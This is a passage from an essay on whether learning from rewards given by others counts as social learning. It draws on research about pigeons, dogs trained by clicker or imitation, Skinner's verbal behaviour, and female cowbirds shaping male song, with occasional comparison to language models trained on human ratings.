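Lind and colleagues took twelve terms for social learning from Hoppitt and Laland's book and concluded that their own model could account for ten. One of the ten is inadvertent coaching, in which an animal's reactions change what another animal does. Of the twelve, it is the most similar to rating a language model's answers, and they explain it as reinforcement. Anyone who treats reinforcement as a sign of asocial learning would have to stop counting inadvertent coaching as social learning.

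The two exceptions are learning a response only by watching it and imitating an unfamiliar action. The model allows neither, because its animals learn responses only by performing them. Heyes's theory is less restrictive, and an experiment she describes suggests that the model is too restrictive. Pigeons watched other pigeons peck for food lit in one colour and step for food lit in another. The experimenters then made one colour unattractive, for example by repeatedly showing it without food. When the observers could act for themselves, they were less likely to perform the action that had produced that colour. They had apparently learned which action led to which result by watching, much as rats learn which lever gives sugar by pressing it.

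Lind and colleagues simulated five situations and explained how the model could cover the others, but they did not fit it to data from particular experiments. They showed that ordinary association could produce most kinds of social learning, but did not show that it does.

### The case for specialised mechanisms

Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) accept in *Social Learning Strategies* that social and asocial learning overlap, but deny that association explains all social learning. They object that Heyes reaches her conclusion partly by leaving out language and teaching, which they think rely on specialised mechanisms.

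They also dispute her evidence. Even solitary animals meet mates, siblings and neighbours, so natural selection could have favoured learning from others in tortoises as well. The correlation across primates is imperfect, so some species may have evolved special abilities. Studies of individuals also conflict. In some birds and in humans, individuals that did well at social learning tended to do well at asocial learning, but sparrows and marmosets that did well at one tended to do badly at the other.

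Other experiments show that animals respond differently to social and non-social information. Bumblebees, for example, learn differently when the cue is another bee than when it is inanimate. Two species of stickleback watched one group of fish feeding at a rich patch and another at a poor patch. Later, with the other fish gone, only the ninespine sticklebacks preferred the rich patch. Kendal and colleagues say that associative learning cannot explain why the species differed under identical conditions. This conclusion seems premature, because two species could learn in the same way but pay attention to different things.

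Kendal and colleagues' evidence from children, chimpanzees and gorillas is harder to reconcile with Heyes's view. These learners did better with animate models than with inanimate ones, and Kendal and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper encoding and better memory rather than to attention alone. If they are right, something about how information is stored is special to social learning, whereas Heyes thinks social and asocial learning store information in the same way. Even so, Kendal and colleagues conclude only that nobody yet knows whether the two kinds of learning rely entirely on the same mechanisms.

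Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, thinks that experience and general learning processes explain much of the variation in social learning, but that evolved specialisations probably also exist. He warns that it is as easy to invent an untested associative explanation as an untested evolutionary one. Gweon (2024), in *Social Learning*, considers a single mechanism unlikely in humans, since even young children ask questions and consider whom to learn from.

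### Newer evidence from behaviour and the brain

Recent experiments on people mostly support a shared mechanism. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, ran six experiments with 1,941 participants. In the first, people chose between coloured squares for a reward and could see what others had chosen. The majority favoured the better square for some participants and the worse one for the rest. When they then saw two new colours, 92% of the first group and 30% of the second followed the majority on their first choice, so they had learned from their own rewards whether to copy other people.

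The sixth experiment tested more directly whether people learn about social and non-social cues in the same way. Participants learned which of two colours was usually rewarded, once by themselves and once while seeing other people's choices, which also pointed to the better colour. If a single mechanism divides credit for the reward between cues, people should learn less about the colour when other people's choices also predict the reward. Later, when other people's choices were no longer shown, participants did prefer the good colour they had learned about alone to the equally good one they had learned about with social information.

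Brain studies have given more mixed results. Kendal and colleagues point to the gyrus of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that seems to specialise in social information. *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information* (Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues, 2022) points out that participants in the studies that found separate brain activity for social learning usually learned mainly from their own results, with other people's choices as a secondary source. The separate activity might therefore have reflected the difference between main and secondary sources, regardless of which was social.

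To separate the two possibilities, Rybicki and colleagues made social information the main source for one group and personal experience the main source for another. Each participant did the task once on a placebo and once on haloperidol, which blocks some receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. In both groups, the drug affected learning from the main source but not from the secondary one. The main analysis covered only 31 people, but it weakens the earlier evidence for a separate social system. In *The devil is in the task structure*, Nafcha and Hertz (2022) also attribute the conflicting findings to which source the experimenters presented as the main one.

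*Social and asocial learning in zebrafish are encoded by a shared brain network* found something close to Heyes's division between input and learning. Researchers taught zebrafish that a picture of either a fish or a circle meant food, and the fish learned equally well from both. Different brain regions were active in the two cases, but the analysis suggested a common learning module, with an additional module for social stimuli.

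Whether social learning has its own mechanism in humans is still an open question. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reports that one part of the prefrontal cortex responds to unexpected rewards, whether they go to oneself or to someone else. A different part responds when another person makes an unexpected choice. Morishita and Suzuki think researchers need more evidence to decide whether people use specifically social mechanisms when they choose how to learn from others.

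Most of these experiments vary where a cue comes from, but a rater supplies the reward, and there is less evidence about rewards that come from other people. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a brain-imaging study of 20 people, found that expecting money and expecting a social reward activated several of the same regions, but it did not test learning. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites work showing that dopamine neurons in mice respond to the difference between expected and actual social rewards, and that this response drives learning. The paper hypothesizes that in people, praise works through the same pathway as other rewards.

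### Why the algorithm does not settle the question

Zebra finch song shows most clearly why the shortcut fails. A young male memorises an adult's song and later practises alone until he can reproduce it. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, researchers usually understand this copying as reinforcement learning, in which the bird judges his own attempts. In support of this view, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, found that dopamine in the brain rose when young finches sang successfully and fell when they did not.

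The finch therefore learns to sing by trial and error, as the rat learns to press a lever. Yet biologists regard his song as a standard example of social learning, because he got it from an adult. The definitions of social learning are based on where the learner's experience came from, and none of them mentions an algorithm. If the same kind of algorithm can produce both social and asocial learning, then we can't tell which kind a language model is doing just from the fact that it learns by reinforcement. This would be true even if Kendal and colleagues were right that some other social learning uses specialised mechanisms.

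## Rats and dogs rewarded by people

Psychologists have put animals that people reward into opposite categories. B. F. Skinner classified behavior by where the reward comes from, so he grouped a rat that an experimenter feeds with a person who asks for a glass of water. Researchers who compare dog-training methods consider whether the dog has watched anybody perform the action. They say that a dog learns individually if its owner trains it with food without demonstrating the action.

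### Skinner's definition of verbal behaviour

In 1934 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead challenged Skinner to explain what made Whitehead say "No black scorpion is falling on this table." Skinner worked on his answer for 23 years. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957, extended edition 2020), he argues that people learn to speak the way rats learn to press levers, through the consequences of what they do.

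Skinner defined verbal behaviour as "behavior reinforced through the mediation of other persons", though he was not trying to define social learning. A thirsty woman who walks to the tap gets water by acting on the physical world. If she asks for water instead, she gets a drink only if somebody brings one. The behaviour can take any form, so Skinner also counts pointing, clapping to call a servant, and the movements of a telegraph operator's wrist.

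Skinner knew that this definition also covers many laboratory animals. In a footnote he wrote that an animal and the experimenter who rewards it make up "a small but genuine verbal community", with the animal as speaker and the experimenter as listener, though he expected some readers to find the idea improper. He also included animals rewarded by an apparatus, as long as somebody designed it to reward them much as a normal listener would.

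Skinner later narrowed his definition of verbal behavior, for reasons Palmer (2008) traces in *On Skinner's Definition of Verbal Behavior*. Waving a fly off the potato salad works by affecting another organism, but it isn't verbal in any useful sense. Skinner considered requiring that the listener's response be learned. But painting a mother and child would still have counted as verbal if the picture moved people because of what they had learned about mothers and children. He finally required the listener to respond in ways "conditioned precisely in order to reinforce the behavior of the speaker".

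Skinner explained the new condition with two ways to turn a horse. A horse turns towards a lump of sugar because similar-looking things have tasted sweet before, and nobody had to teach it this for a rider's convenience. An untrained horse does not turn when the reins lightly touch its neck. Trainers use whip or heel to teach horses to turn at the touch, specifically to give riders a means of control, so the rider's touch is verbal and the horse is the listener.

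By the same reasoning, a dog is the speaker while it tries out movements and its trainer rewards some of them. Once the dog has learned to sit at a word, the person who says the word is the speaker, and the dog has become a specially trained listener.

### The objection that the definition covers too much

The psychologist Steven Hayes objected to Skinner's definition of verbal behavior with an example that Palmer retells. Two rats are pressing levers in identical boxes, and on average every fifth press brings a pellet. An experimenter delivers the pellets in one box. In the other, the back of the lever knocks against an open bag, which spills pellets at the same rate. By Skinner's definition, only the first rat is behaving verbally. But if someone swapped the rats, both would carry on as before after a short adjustment.

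This is awkward for Skinner because he wanted to classify behaviour by the conditions that produce and maintain it, and these seem to be the same for both rats. Meindl, Miller and Ivy (2018), in *Explaining Language*, make the same objection with an example about people. One person buys a soda from an ordinary vending machine, and another buys one from a machine that looks the same but has a man inside trained to hand over the right can. The two customers could change places without behaving any differently, so Meindl and colleagues see little use in calling only one purchase verbal.

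They also object that the narrower definition requires too much knowledge of the listener's past. Suppose a French child staying with a German family points at a bowl of lollipops, asks for one in French, and gets it. If the family knows no French, they have probably learned to respond to pointing but not to the French word, so under the narrower definition the pointing would be verbal but the speaking might not be.

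Palmer considers the two rats a forceful objection but thinks it would not have troubled Skinner. Definitions of natural things, such as trees and shrubs, have clear cases and doubtful ones. He considers the rat a doubtful case, the rider with the reins a somewhat clearer one, and most human speech a clear one.

He also argues that the rats are less alike than they look. The experimenter could decide to give one rat a pellet for every press, or twenty. The other rat can expect only a fifth of a pellet per press, and only until the bag is empty.

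Palmer's first argument is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't tell us how to classify the rat. In his second, he identifies a real difference between the two rats, which is that somebody can change the rule for one of them. But unless the experimenter changes it, both rats learn the same thing from the same experience. As Palmer acknowledges, the rat has no part in deciding whether the rule changes, whereas people in conversation take turns as speaker and listener and can change their conventions together.

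The dispute may be partly about what a definition is for. Hayes and his colleagues define verbal behaviour as relating events to one another in certain ways, and their definition does not mention who gives the reward. Schoneberger (2025), whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, concludes that Skinner was reporting how people customarily use the term, while Hayes's group was partly proposing a new use for it.

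Calling learning social because another individual supplies the reward means that two learners can have identical experiences and still get different labels. Skinner's definition faces the same objection, but the objection is less damaging to a definition of social learning, because "social" was always meant to describe where the learner's experience came from. Many ordinary classifications also depend on origin, such as when a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of who printed it.

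### Two ways of training a dog

The animal behaviour researchers Claudia Fugazza and Ádám Miklósi have compared two methods of training dogs. One is shaping with a clicker, a small device that the trainer sounds just before giving food. The other is "Do as I do", which Fugazza introduced into dog training. To teach it, the trainer performs an action the dog already knows, says "Do it!", and rewards the dog for doing the same. After enough practice, dogs can copy actions they haven't been trained to do.

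Fugazza and Miklósi (2015), in *Social learning in dog training*, say that clicker training relies on individual learning, while "Do as I do", in which the dog copies a person, relies on social learning. A year earlier, they had tested the two methods by giving owners 15 minutes to get a dog to perform a new action once. Fugazza reports on the blog *Do You Believe in Dog?* that "Do as I do" was faster for complex tasks, such as closing a drawer or opening a locker and picking up an object inside. They found no significant difference for simple tasks, such as ringing a bell or knocking over a bottle.

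The 2015 study tested whether dogs would perform a new action reliably and remember it. Twenty owners used "Do as I do" and 18 used clickers. Each tried to teach their dog to push open a cabinet's sliding door and, in a separate session, to jump in the air. A jump counted if at least the dog's front paws left the ground. Owners had 30 minutes per action to get five correct performances in a row. Those in the clicker group were not allowed to lure the dog or give it hints with their voice or body.

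The researchers then tested memory in the dogs that had succeeded at the second of their two actions. Owners had ten minutes to teach the dog to perform that action in response to a new spoken word. The next day, each owner stood still with eyes closed to avoid giving the dog unintended signals. The owner said the word once in a new place, such as another room, and then once where the dog had been trained.

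| Test | "Do as I do" | Clicker |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door five times in a row within 30 minutes | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Jumped five times in a row within 30 minutes | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Responded to the word a day later in a different place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 |
| Responded to the word a day later in the same place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 |

The differences for the door and for the different place were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Among dogs that succeeded within the time limit, those that copied their owners were faster at both actions.

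Fugazza and Miklósi think that watching the owner gives a dog a mental representation of the action, which helps it remember the action without reminders from its surroundings. This is plausible, but the study can't rule out other explanations because the researchers did not assign dogs to methods at random. They recruited owners who had already passed a "Do as I do" exam with their dogs, and professional trainers who already used clickers. Years of different training might have affected how closely the dogs attended to their owners' words. Poor handling is a less likely explanation, since the professionals were in the group that did worse. The memory test was also small, with only three clicker-trained dogs tested on jumping.

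Two of the dogs that had copied a jump five times never reached the memory test, because their owners could not get them to jump with the verbal command alone. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that seeing the owner jump may only have triggered a movement the dogs were already inclined to make. If so, Heyes would not count their jumping as social learning, because the effect of seeing the owner jump did not last beyond the demonstration.

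### Why only one method counts as social

Fugazza and Miklósi's labels follow the performer criterion, because the important difference between the groups is that only the "Do as I do" dogs saw somebody else perform the action first. In both groups, the dog's owner was present throughout and gave it food for correct actions. The "Do as I do" dogs could also get praise and petting, and they had originally learned the rule of copying through rewards. "Social" therefore can't mean here that a person took part, or that the dog learned without reinforcement.

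*Dog as a model for studying conspecific and heterospecific social learning*, an earlier review by Kubinyi, Pongrácz and Miklósi (2009), helps to explain this choice. It describes social learning as learning by observing knowledgeable individuals. Its example is a box that releases a ball when a dog pushes a lever to either side. A dog could discover this by trial and error, or it could watch a trained dog push the lever to the right with its left paw. No person in the example rewards the dog for getting closer to the lever. If these are the only two possibilities, training by a handler looks like trial and error, because the dog has watched no one.

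Kubinyi and colleagues also treat similarity between the two animals' behaviour as a precondition for social learning. When an owner sits on a chair and uses a clicker to teach a dog to jump, the dog learns to do what the owner wants, but the owner does nothing that resembles a jump.

The other criteria classify the two methods differently. Only the labels in the performer row are Fugazza and Miklósi's own. The rest of the table applies the wording of Heyes and of Hoppitt and Laland to dogs that none of them discussed.

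| Test | Dog that its owner shapes with a clicker | Dog that copies its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction criterion | Social | Social |
| Performer criterion | Not social | Social |
| Transmission criterion | Not transmitted | Probably transmitted |
| Exclusion of teaching | Neither social nor asocial | Neither social nor asocial |
| Passage of information | Yes, about what earns food | Yes, about what earns food and how to do it |

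Transmission is the hardest of these to judge. All the owners had learned to open sliding doors long before the experiment. Those with clickers rewarded door-opening because the researchers had chosen it, and they could have rewarded it just as well without ever having opened a door. Owners who demonstrated the action needed to know how to do it, so their earlier learning contributed to what their dogs learned. Whether the dogs acquired the *same* trait depends on whether pushing a door with a muzzle is the same as sliding it by hand.

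Excluding teaching removes the difference between the methods, because all the owners were trying to get their dogs to learn something. Under the usage in Heyes's 2012 footnote, even copying a deliberate demonstration would not count as social learning, which is the opposite of how Fugazza and Miklósi use the term.

### Replacing the handler with an automatic feeder

One way to test whether a handler contributes anything social to a dog's learning is to imagine replacing the handler with an automatic feeder that gives food on the same schedule. If the dog would learn just as well, the handler seems to have been only a source of food. Hayes's two rats and the two vending machines are versions of this test.

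The feeder has to follow the same rule as the handler, not just give food at the same times. If it replayed the feeding times from yesterday's session, the food would no longer depend on what the dog did. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes a similar experiment in which Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of their behaviour. One took to turning counter-clockwise, another kept tossing its head, and others stepped or hopped from side to side. Skinner thought that each bird was repeating whatever it had happened to be doing when food arrived, and he called the habits superstitious. A dog fed at replayed times could also learn something, but probably not to jump.

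*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* shows the same difference when a trainer is present. The trainer first worked with two sheep, Fauna and Forrest, on a fixed 15-second schedule that ignored what they did. The sheep showed few of the responses the trainer wanted and often moved away. The trainer then made the outcome depend on moving closer, and Fauna did so on 90% of trials. Forrest sometimes followed her, but in two of the first three sessions under the new rule he spent most trials neither facing nor approaching the trainer. The reinforcement was negative, meaning the sheep's response ended something rather than earning them food. The sheep's behaviour changed with the rule, although the trainer was present under both schedules.

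A proper substitute for the handler would therefore need a sensor to detect the dog's movements and a rule for deciding which of them earn food. Nobody in the studies above built one for dogs, but *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?* reports an experiment that replaced part of the handler's role. Two trainers shaped a new behaviour in 51 untrained dogs. Some dogs heard a click before each piece of food, some heard a spoken word, and some just got the food. All three groups learned the behaviour equally well and were equally able to perform it in a new situation. A human voice apparently gave the dogs no advantage over a click or no signal at all. But people still decided when each dog deserved a reward, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a machine made that decision.

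If a machine replaced the handler and applied exactly the same rule, a clicker-trained dog would, in theory, lose nothing its learning depends on. It would make the same movements, hear the same clicks and get the same food. It might miss its owner's company, which could make it less willing to work, and it would lose any hints the owner gave by accident. In Fugazza and Miklósi's study, owners were told not to give hints, so this loss should have been small.

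A dog in "Do as I do" training would lose much more if a feeder replaced the trainer, because a feeder cannot demonstrate actions such as jumping or opening a door. So far, the substitution test supports Fugazza and Miklósi's labels for the two methods.

But a machine can also replace some of what a demonstrator does. Kubinyi and colleagues describe the "ghost condition", in which an animal sees the lever on the box move by itself and the ball come out. Some observers could learn from this that the ball can be obtained, and then find their own way to get it. Learning about a result from another animal and reaching it by one's own method is called emulation, which Kubinyi and colleagues list as a mechanism of social learning. If learning were asocial whenever a machine could have provided the same experience, emulation would not be social learning in any case where the ghost condition worked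 as well as a real demonstrator.

The substitution test can therefore show only that a dog's way of learning does not depend on whether a person or a machine delivers the reward, as one would expect if animals learn from each other by the same mechanisms they use alone. It can't show that a dog with a real handler learned nothing from that handler, just as a cook who learned a recipe from her mother didn't learn it alone merely because she could have learned it from a book.

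### The plan behind the rewards

A defender of the handler's role can also point out that somebody has to set the feeder's rule by choosing the target behaviour, deciding which early attempts are close enough to reward, and judging when to demand more. Fugazza and Miklósi mention this when they write that trainers break a complex action into simpler steps "according to a plan or programme", but they describe the trainer's main role as delivering the click at the right moment, followed by food.

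An environment that people have left alone contains no plan for what an animal should learn. A dog by itself might learn to slide open a cabinet door if there were food behind it. It would have no comparable reason to learn to jump at nothing in the middle of a room, because jumping there brings no food unless somebody has decided that it should. The handler conveys this decision to the dog through the timing of each reward.

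*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* compares Skinner and Thorndike's view of learning from consequences with Darwin's account of evolution. In their view, successful actions become more common automatically, as successful variations do in a species, without any intelligence choosing among them. A pigeon breeder who wants longer tail feathers relies on the same heredity that operates in wild pigeons, but the birds end up with long tails because the breeder wanted them to. This suggests that a handler can likewise use an automatic process to produce behaviour that the handler chose.

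A plan can also make learning much faster. In a simplified example, a dog can hold its head at any of 16 heights, and only one is correct. If a feeder gives food only for the correct height, a dog that never repeats a mistake will need 8.5 tries on average to find it. If a trainer could instead tell the dog after each try which half of the remaining heights contains the correct one, four answers would be enough, because halving 16 four times leaves one. Real dogs are not this systematic, and a click carries less information than these answers would. But by rewarding partial success, a trainer gives the dog useful information long before it gets the whole action right.

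Skinner's demonstration with the Dalmatian Agnes shows that someone other than the trainer can choose the target behaviour. Agnes learned to run up a wall because a journalist asked for it, though he neither demonstrated it to her nor trained her. If he had asked for something else, her behaviour would have been different. In a second demonstration that Peterson describes, Skinner's student Charles Ferster used the same method to teach her to open a kitchen wastebasket by pressing its pedal.

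Skinner hints at a similar argument in his footnote about verbal communities of animals and experimenters. He wrote it while discussing the "abstract tact", roughly a label for a single property of things, such as redness. In lectures from 1948 that Palmer quotes, he called responding to a single property "an exclusively verbal accomplishment". One might think so because an animal would probably need somebody to reward it for redness alone before it learned to respond to redness in fruit, bricks and ribbons alike. Ripe fruit rewards an animal that responds to redness, softness and smell together. If an apparatus rewarded redness alone, it would be because a person had built it to.

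If a plan behind the reward is enough to make learning social, then a rat alone in a lever box is a social learner, because an experimenter chose to make food depend on pressing the lever. Wild rats don't encounter levers that deliver pellets. This is a problem for the argument from the plan, since the rat alone in its box is the standard example of asocial learning.

Requiring the planner to respond to what the learner does, as a handler does when raising the standard, may not save the example. It would exclude an experimenter who sets a rule and leaves the room, but a machine could also raise the standard by following instructions somebody wrote beforehand. It is hard to see why the same instructions should make learning social only when a person carries them out. Skinner avoided this problem by counting both the experimenter and the suitably designed apparatus. But then, as Meindl and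 colleagues point out about machines in general, "mediation" by other people starts to lose its meaning. Few people would call pressing an elevator button a social act, even though an engineer programmed the elevator to come when somebody presses it.

The plan is better used to test what the learner's behaviour depends on, by varying one thing at a time. If an automatic feeder follows a handler's rule exactly, the dog should learn the same action. If a new handler wants a different action and rewards that instead, the dog will learn the new action, even though a person is still giving the food. What the dog learns therefore depends on what somebody chose to reward, not on whether that person delivers the food. The same reasoning would apply to a reward model that scores answers in place of human raters.

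By this reasoning, the information the handler supplies is about what the handler wants. A dog that jumps for food has learned that jumping brings food, but not why anyone would want it to jump, and it need not have learned that anyone wants anything. Agnes had little to learn beyond which behaviour brought food, since running up a wall is of no use to a dog. A guide dog that stops at kerbs is different, because its trainer used knowledge of traffic to choose the behaviour. The dog's behaviour reflects that knowledge even though the dog doesn't have it, as with the bird whose neighbour could see the hawk.

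Not everyone who rewards a dog is trying to train it. Someone who gives a begging dog a piece of chicken at dinner may only want to be left in peace. The dog still learns to beg, and it learns this from how people respond to it, though none of them meant to teach it begging and most would rather it stopped.

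## Male cowbirds whose song is shaped by females

Female brown-headed cowbirds, like people who feed a begging dog, may reward a behaviour without trying to teach it. Males of this common North American songbird court with songs about one second long. When a male sings a song that a female prefers, she sometimes flicks out a wing, and he then tends to sing it more often. He can't have copied the song from her, because females do not sing these songs.

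A female cowbird may have learned her song preference by listening to older males. If so, her response to a young male could pass their song on to him.

### How West and King found the wing stroke

Female cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, which raise the young. Meredith West and Andrew King wanted to know how a cowbird learns to sing without cowbird parents around it. They found early on that young males from North Carolina did not develop normal song when they grew up with females from Texas, where cowbirds have a different dialect. This puzzled them because most theories of the time explained song learning by imitation, and female cowbirds don't sing.

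In Sridhar's interview *Revisiting West and King 1988* (2020), West recalls how she and King found the answer. They kept birds in sound-attenuating chambers, usually one male with two females, and recorded them for about two hours each morning all spring. Watching the birds live, they saw nothing to explain the effect. In March 1987 they slowed down a videotape and saw females responding to song with a quick wing movement, which they named the wing stroke. A male that saw one sometimes jumped off his perch. They published the finding in *Nature* the following year.

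Females rarely give wing strokes. In *Singing, socializing, and the music effect*, West, King and Goldstein (2003) report that females ignore most of what males sing, and suggest that this is why males find a response so striking. A male that gets a wing stroke may hop excitedly towards the female and repeat the song that drew the response. Males also seem to remember these songs and keep them for later. Remembering matters for the classification because Heyes would not count the change as learning if a male repeated the song only while he was still excited.

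West and King had already developed a way to measure a song's attractiveness to females. They kept females in breeding condition away from males and played them only six songs a day. A female either arched her back and parted her feathers, as she does when mating, or paid no visible attention. The more often a song drew this posture, the more "potent" West and King called it. *Is Female Visual Signaling to Male Song Socially Regulated in Brown‐headed Cowbirds?* (Dohme, King and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier studies had shown that wing strokes predict a song's quality. A wing stroke, sometimes made months before the breeding season, therefore seems to express a preference that also affects mating.

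A later experiment compared young males living with local females to young males living with females from a distant population. The local females gave more wing strokes and more often responded by quickly opening and closing their beaks. The males living with them needed less practice to sing mature songs, and their songs were more potent. Smith, King and West (2000) add in *A role of her own* that captive females can affect which song elements a male keeps or drops, and can stimulate him to improvise.

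These results suggest, but don't prove, that wing strokes reinforce songs. The local females may have differed from the distant ones in other ways, and the birds that exchanged more signals also spent longer interacting. West and colleagues suggest that a wing stroke may reinforce the act of repeating a song more than the song's structure. A male would then learn to repeat himself when a female pays attention, without learning much about what she likes. An experimenter could test whether wing strokes reinforce particular songs by producing artificial wing strokes after songs chosen at random. If the males came to favour those songs, the wing strokes must have been responsible.

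If wing strokes make the male sing the preceding song more often, they are reinforcers in Skinner's sense. Under Heyes's wording, the male, like a clicker-trained dog, is then a social learner by the interaction criterion but not by the performer criterion. West recalls that birdsong researchers took a couple of years to accept the finding, and did so only when Peter Marler, a leading figure in the field, added it to his theory as "action-based learning".

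### When encouragement counts as teaching

Someone might say that the female teaches the male his song. Older definitions of teaching required an intention to educate, which is very hard to establish in animals. In 1992 Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed a definition based on what an observer can see. As Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008) explain in *Lessons from animal teaching*, it has three conditions:

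1. The teacher changes its behaviour only when a naive animal is present.
2. The change costs the teacher something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit.
3. As a result, the naive animal acquires knowledge or a skill earlier or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would not have learned at all.

Meerkats show that teaching requires little understanding from the teacher. Adults usually kill or disable prey before giving it to young pups, and give older pups more intact prey. When researchers played recordings of older pups' begging calls to groups with young pups, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not yet handle. The adults evidently responded to the calls rather than judging the pups' skill. They still meet all three conditions for teaching. They spend time watching the pups and risk losing the prey, and pups that practised on live scorpions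 without stings later handled scorpions better than siblings that had received dead ones.

Caro and Hauser called this opportunity teaching, because the adult puts the pup in a situation where it can learn. They contrasted it with coaching, in which the teacher directly encourages or punishes what the pupil does. Coaching is much closer to reward from a human trainer.

A female cowbird encourages the male's singing with a wing stroke, but she probably does not meet the second condition. The stroke is part of courtship, so she may benefit from it at once, whatever the male learns. Hoppitt and colleagues therefore do not count it as teaching.

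They also think the condition about costs can be too broad. A parent that feeds its young meets this condition and may pass on its taste in food, but it may feed them only because they would otherwise die. If a behaviour would benefit the animal even if no other animal learned from it, they want evidence that natural selection has modified it to promote learning. One possible sign is that the teacher adjusts to the pupil. For example, an ant leading a nestmate to food runs quickly only after the follower's antennae tap it. The journey takes the leader about four times as long as it would alone.

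### Teaching as a separate dimension

Biologists had usually listed teaching alongside imitation and local enhancement as a way animals learn from each other. Hoppitt and colleagues object that imitation and local enhancement describe what happens in the learner, whereas teaching describes what the other animal's behaviour is for. They therefore treat teaching as a second dimension, dividing each process by whether the other animal's behaviour is adapted to help the learner.

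| Process in the learner | Inadvertent form | Teaching form |
|---|---|---|
| Local enhancement | Guppies follow informed guppies to food | An ant leads a nestmate to food and adjusts its pace |
| Observational conditioning | Blackbirds learn to recognise predators by seeing other birds mob unfamiliar objects | Adult pied babblers call before feeding nestlings, which learn to connect the call with food |
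| Imitation | Birds copy unfamiliar sounds | A tennis coach demonstrates a shot |
| Opportunity providing | Young black rats steal partly stripped pine cones from their mothers and learn to strip them | Meerkats give pups disabled scorpions |
| Coaching | A female cowbird's wing strokes encourage a male's song | A mother hen draws her chicks away from food she perceives as unpalatable |

"Inadvertent" here means that the behaviour is not an adaptation for passing on knowledge or skills, even if the animal does not act by accident. Teaching does not require the teacher to intend anything.

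This scheme contradicts Heyes's 2012 footnote, which would exclude the whole right-hand column from social learning. Hoppitt and colleagues hold that the learner in each row goes through the same process whether or not the other animal is teaching.

Their scheme works better for cases like the cowbird. If someone found that wing strokes had evolved partly because females do better when they train their males, the male's learning would no longer count as social under Heyes's usage. In the table, the case would only move one column to the right. Biologists can also test the scheme. If teaching evolves out of the inadvertent forms, meerkats should not teach by demonstration, because nobody has found imitation in meerkats or other carnivores.

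The hen is a less convincing example of coaching. A mother hen attracts her chicks to good food by calling and pecking at food and at the ground. Nicol and Pope reported in 1996 that hens called more intensely when their chicks ate food that the hens took to be unpalatable. Like a coach, the hen appears to respond to what she perceives as a learner's mistake, rather than merely to the presence of chicks.

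Hoppitt and colleagues call the display only a candidate for coaching. They find only weak evidence that the hen loses anything by displaying or that the chicks learn from it. Chicks pick up arbitrary food preferences from their mothers, which is indirect support, but the display could have evolved just to stop them eating something poisonous at that moment.

The hen's display also probably doesn't work by reward or punishment. Chicks tend to peck where they see others pecking, and Hoppitt and colleagues suggest that the display evolved as an exaggerated version of that stimulus. If so, it seems closer to local enhancement, since the hen draws the chick to a better place without making bad food any less rewarding to eat. The female cowbird's wing stroke seems the clearer case of one animal reinforcing another's behavior, even though it isn't teaching.

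### How a female could pass on a song she never sings

In their 2013 book, Hoppitt and Laland use cowbirds as a possible example of a trait that passes from one animal to another through an intermediary. Suppose the older males in a flock often sing a particular type of song. The song could then spread in four steps:

1. A young female hears the song and comes to prefer it.
2. When she is older, she responds with wing strokes if a young male sings it.
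3. He sings it more often.
4. Other young females hear it from him and come to prefer it too.

The song has then passed from older males to a younger one through a female that never sang it, and the preference has passed from one female to others through a male.

This would satisfy the transmission criterion, because the older males' learning of the song lastingly increased how often the young male sings it. If he could already sing the song and the females' wing strokes only made him sing it more, they affected his performance rather than his acquisition. They may also affect acquisition if, as Smith and colleagues think, females influence which elements he keeps.

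In the invented case earlier, a bird pushed seeds to its neighbour for turning left, and it could pass on this habit only if it had learned the habit itself. The cowbird chain shows that an animal can also transmit a behaviour it has never performed, by rewarding it in others, provided that the animal acquired its preference, directly or indirectly, from others that had performed the behaviour.

That condition matters because females might instead inherit their preference. Young males would then still learn from wing strokes, and all the males in a region might still sing alike, but no male would sing a song because an earlier male had learned it. In Galef's terms, each generation would learn from the same surroundings, which would include the females.

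An observer could not tell these possibilities apart by watching one male and one female, because in both cases he sings, she moves her wing, and he sings the same song again. Whether she is transmitting anything depends on how she came to like the song, which may have happened before the male hatched.

### Evidence from Freeberg's aviaries

Todd Freeberg tested whether cowbirds can acquire courtship habits from the adults they live with. Freeberg and White (2006) review the experiments in *Social Traditions and the Maintenance and Loss of Geographic Variation*. Freeberg caught young males and females in South Dakota in late summer, after they had left their foster parents, and divided them among four large aviaries in Indiana. They spent the winter with adults from South Dakota in two of the aviaries and with adults from Indiana, where males sing different songs, in the other two. In spring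 he put young birds from both backgrounds together in a fifth aviary, making sure that no male already knew any of the females, and recorded which ones paired.

The birds mostly paired with others that had the same kind of upbringing. To test whether the habit would outlast the original adults, Freeberg then housed these birds, now adults, with another group of young birds. The young birds and the adults all came from South Dakota, and the only difference was whether the adults had grown up among birds from South Dakota or from Indiana.

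| Test | Pairings or choices within the same background |
|---|---|
| First generation, first breeding season | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| First generation, second breeding season | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| First generation, each female tested alone with one male at a time | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Second generation, first breeding season | 22 of 31 (71%) |

If background had made no difference, about half of the pairings would have been within the same group. The test of females on their own is especially useful evidence about preferences, because other females could not interfere and males could not compete with each other.

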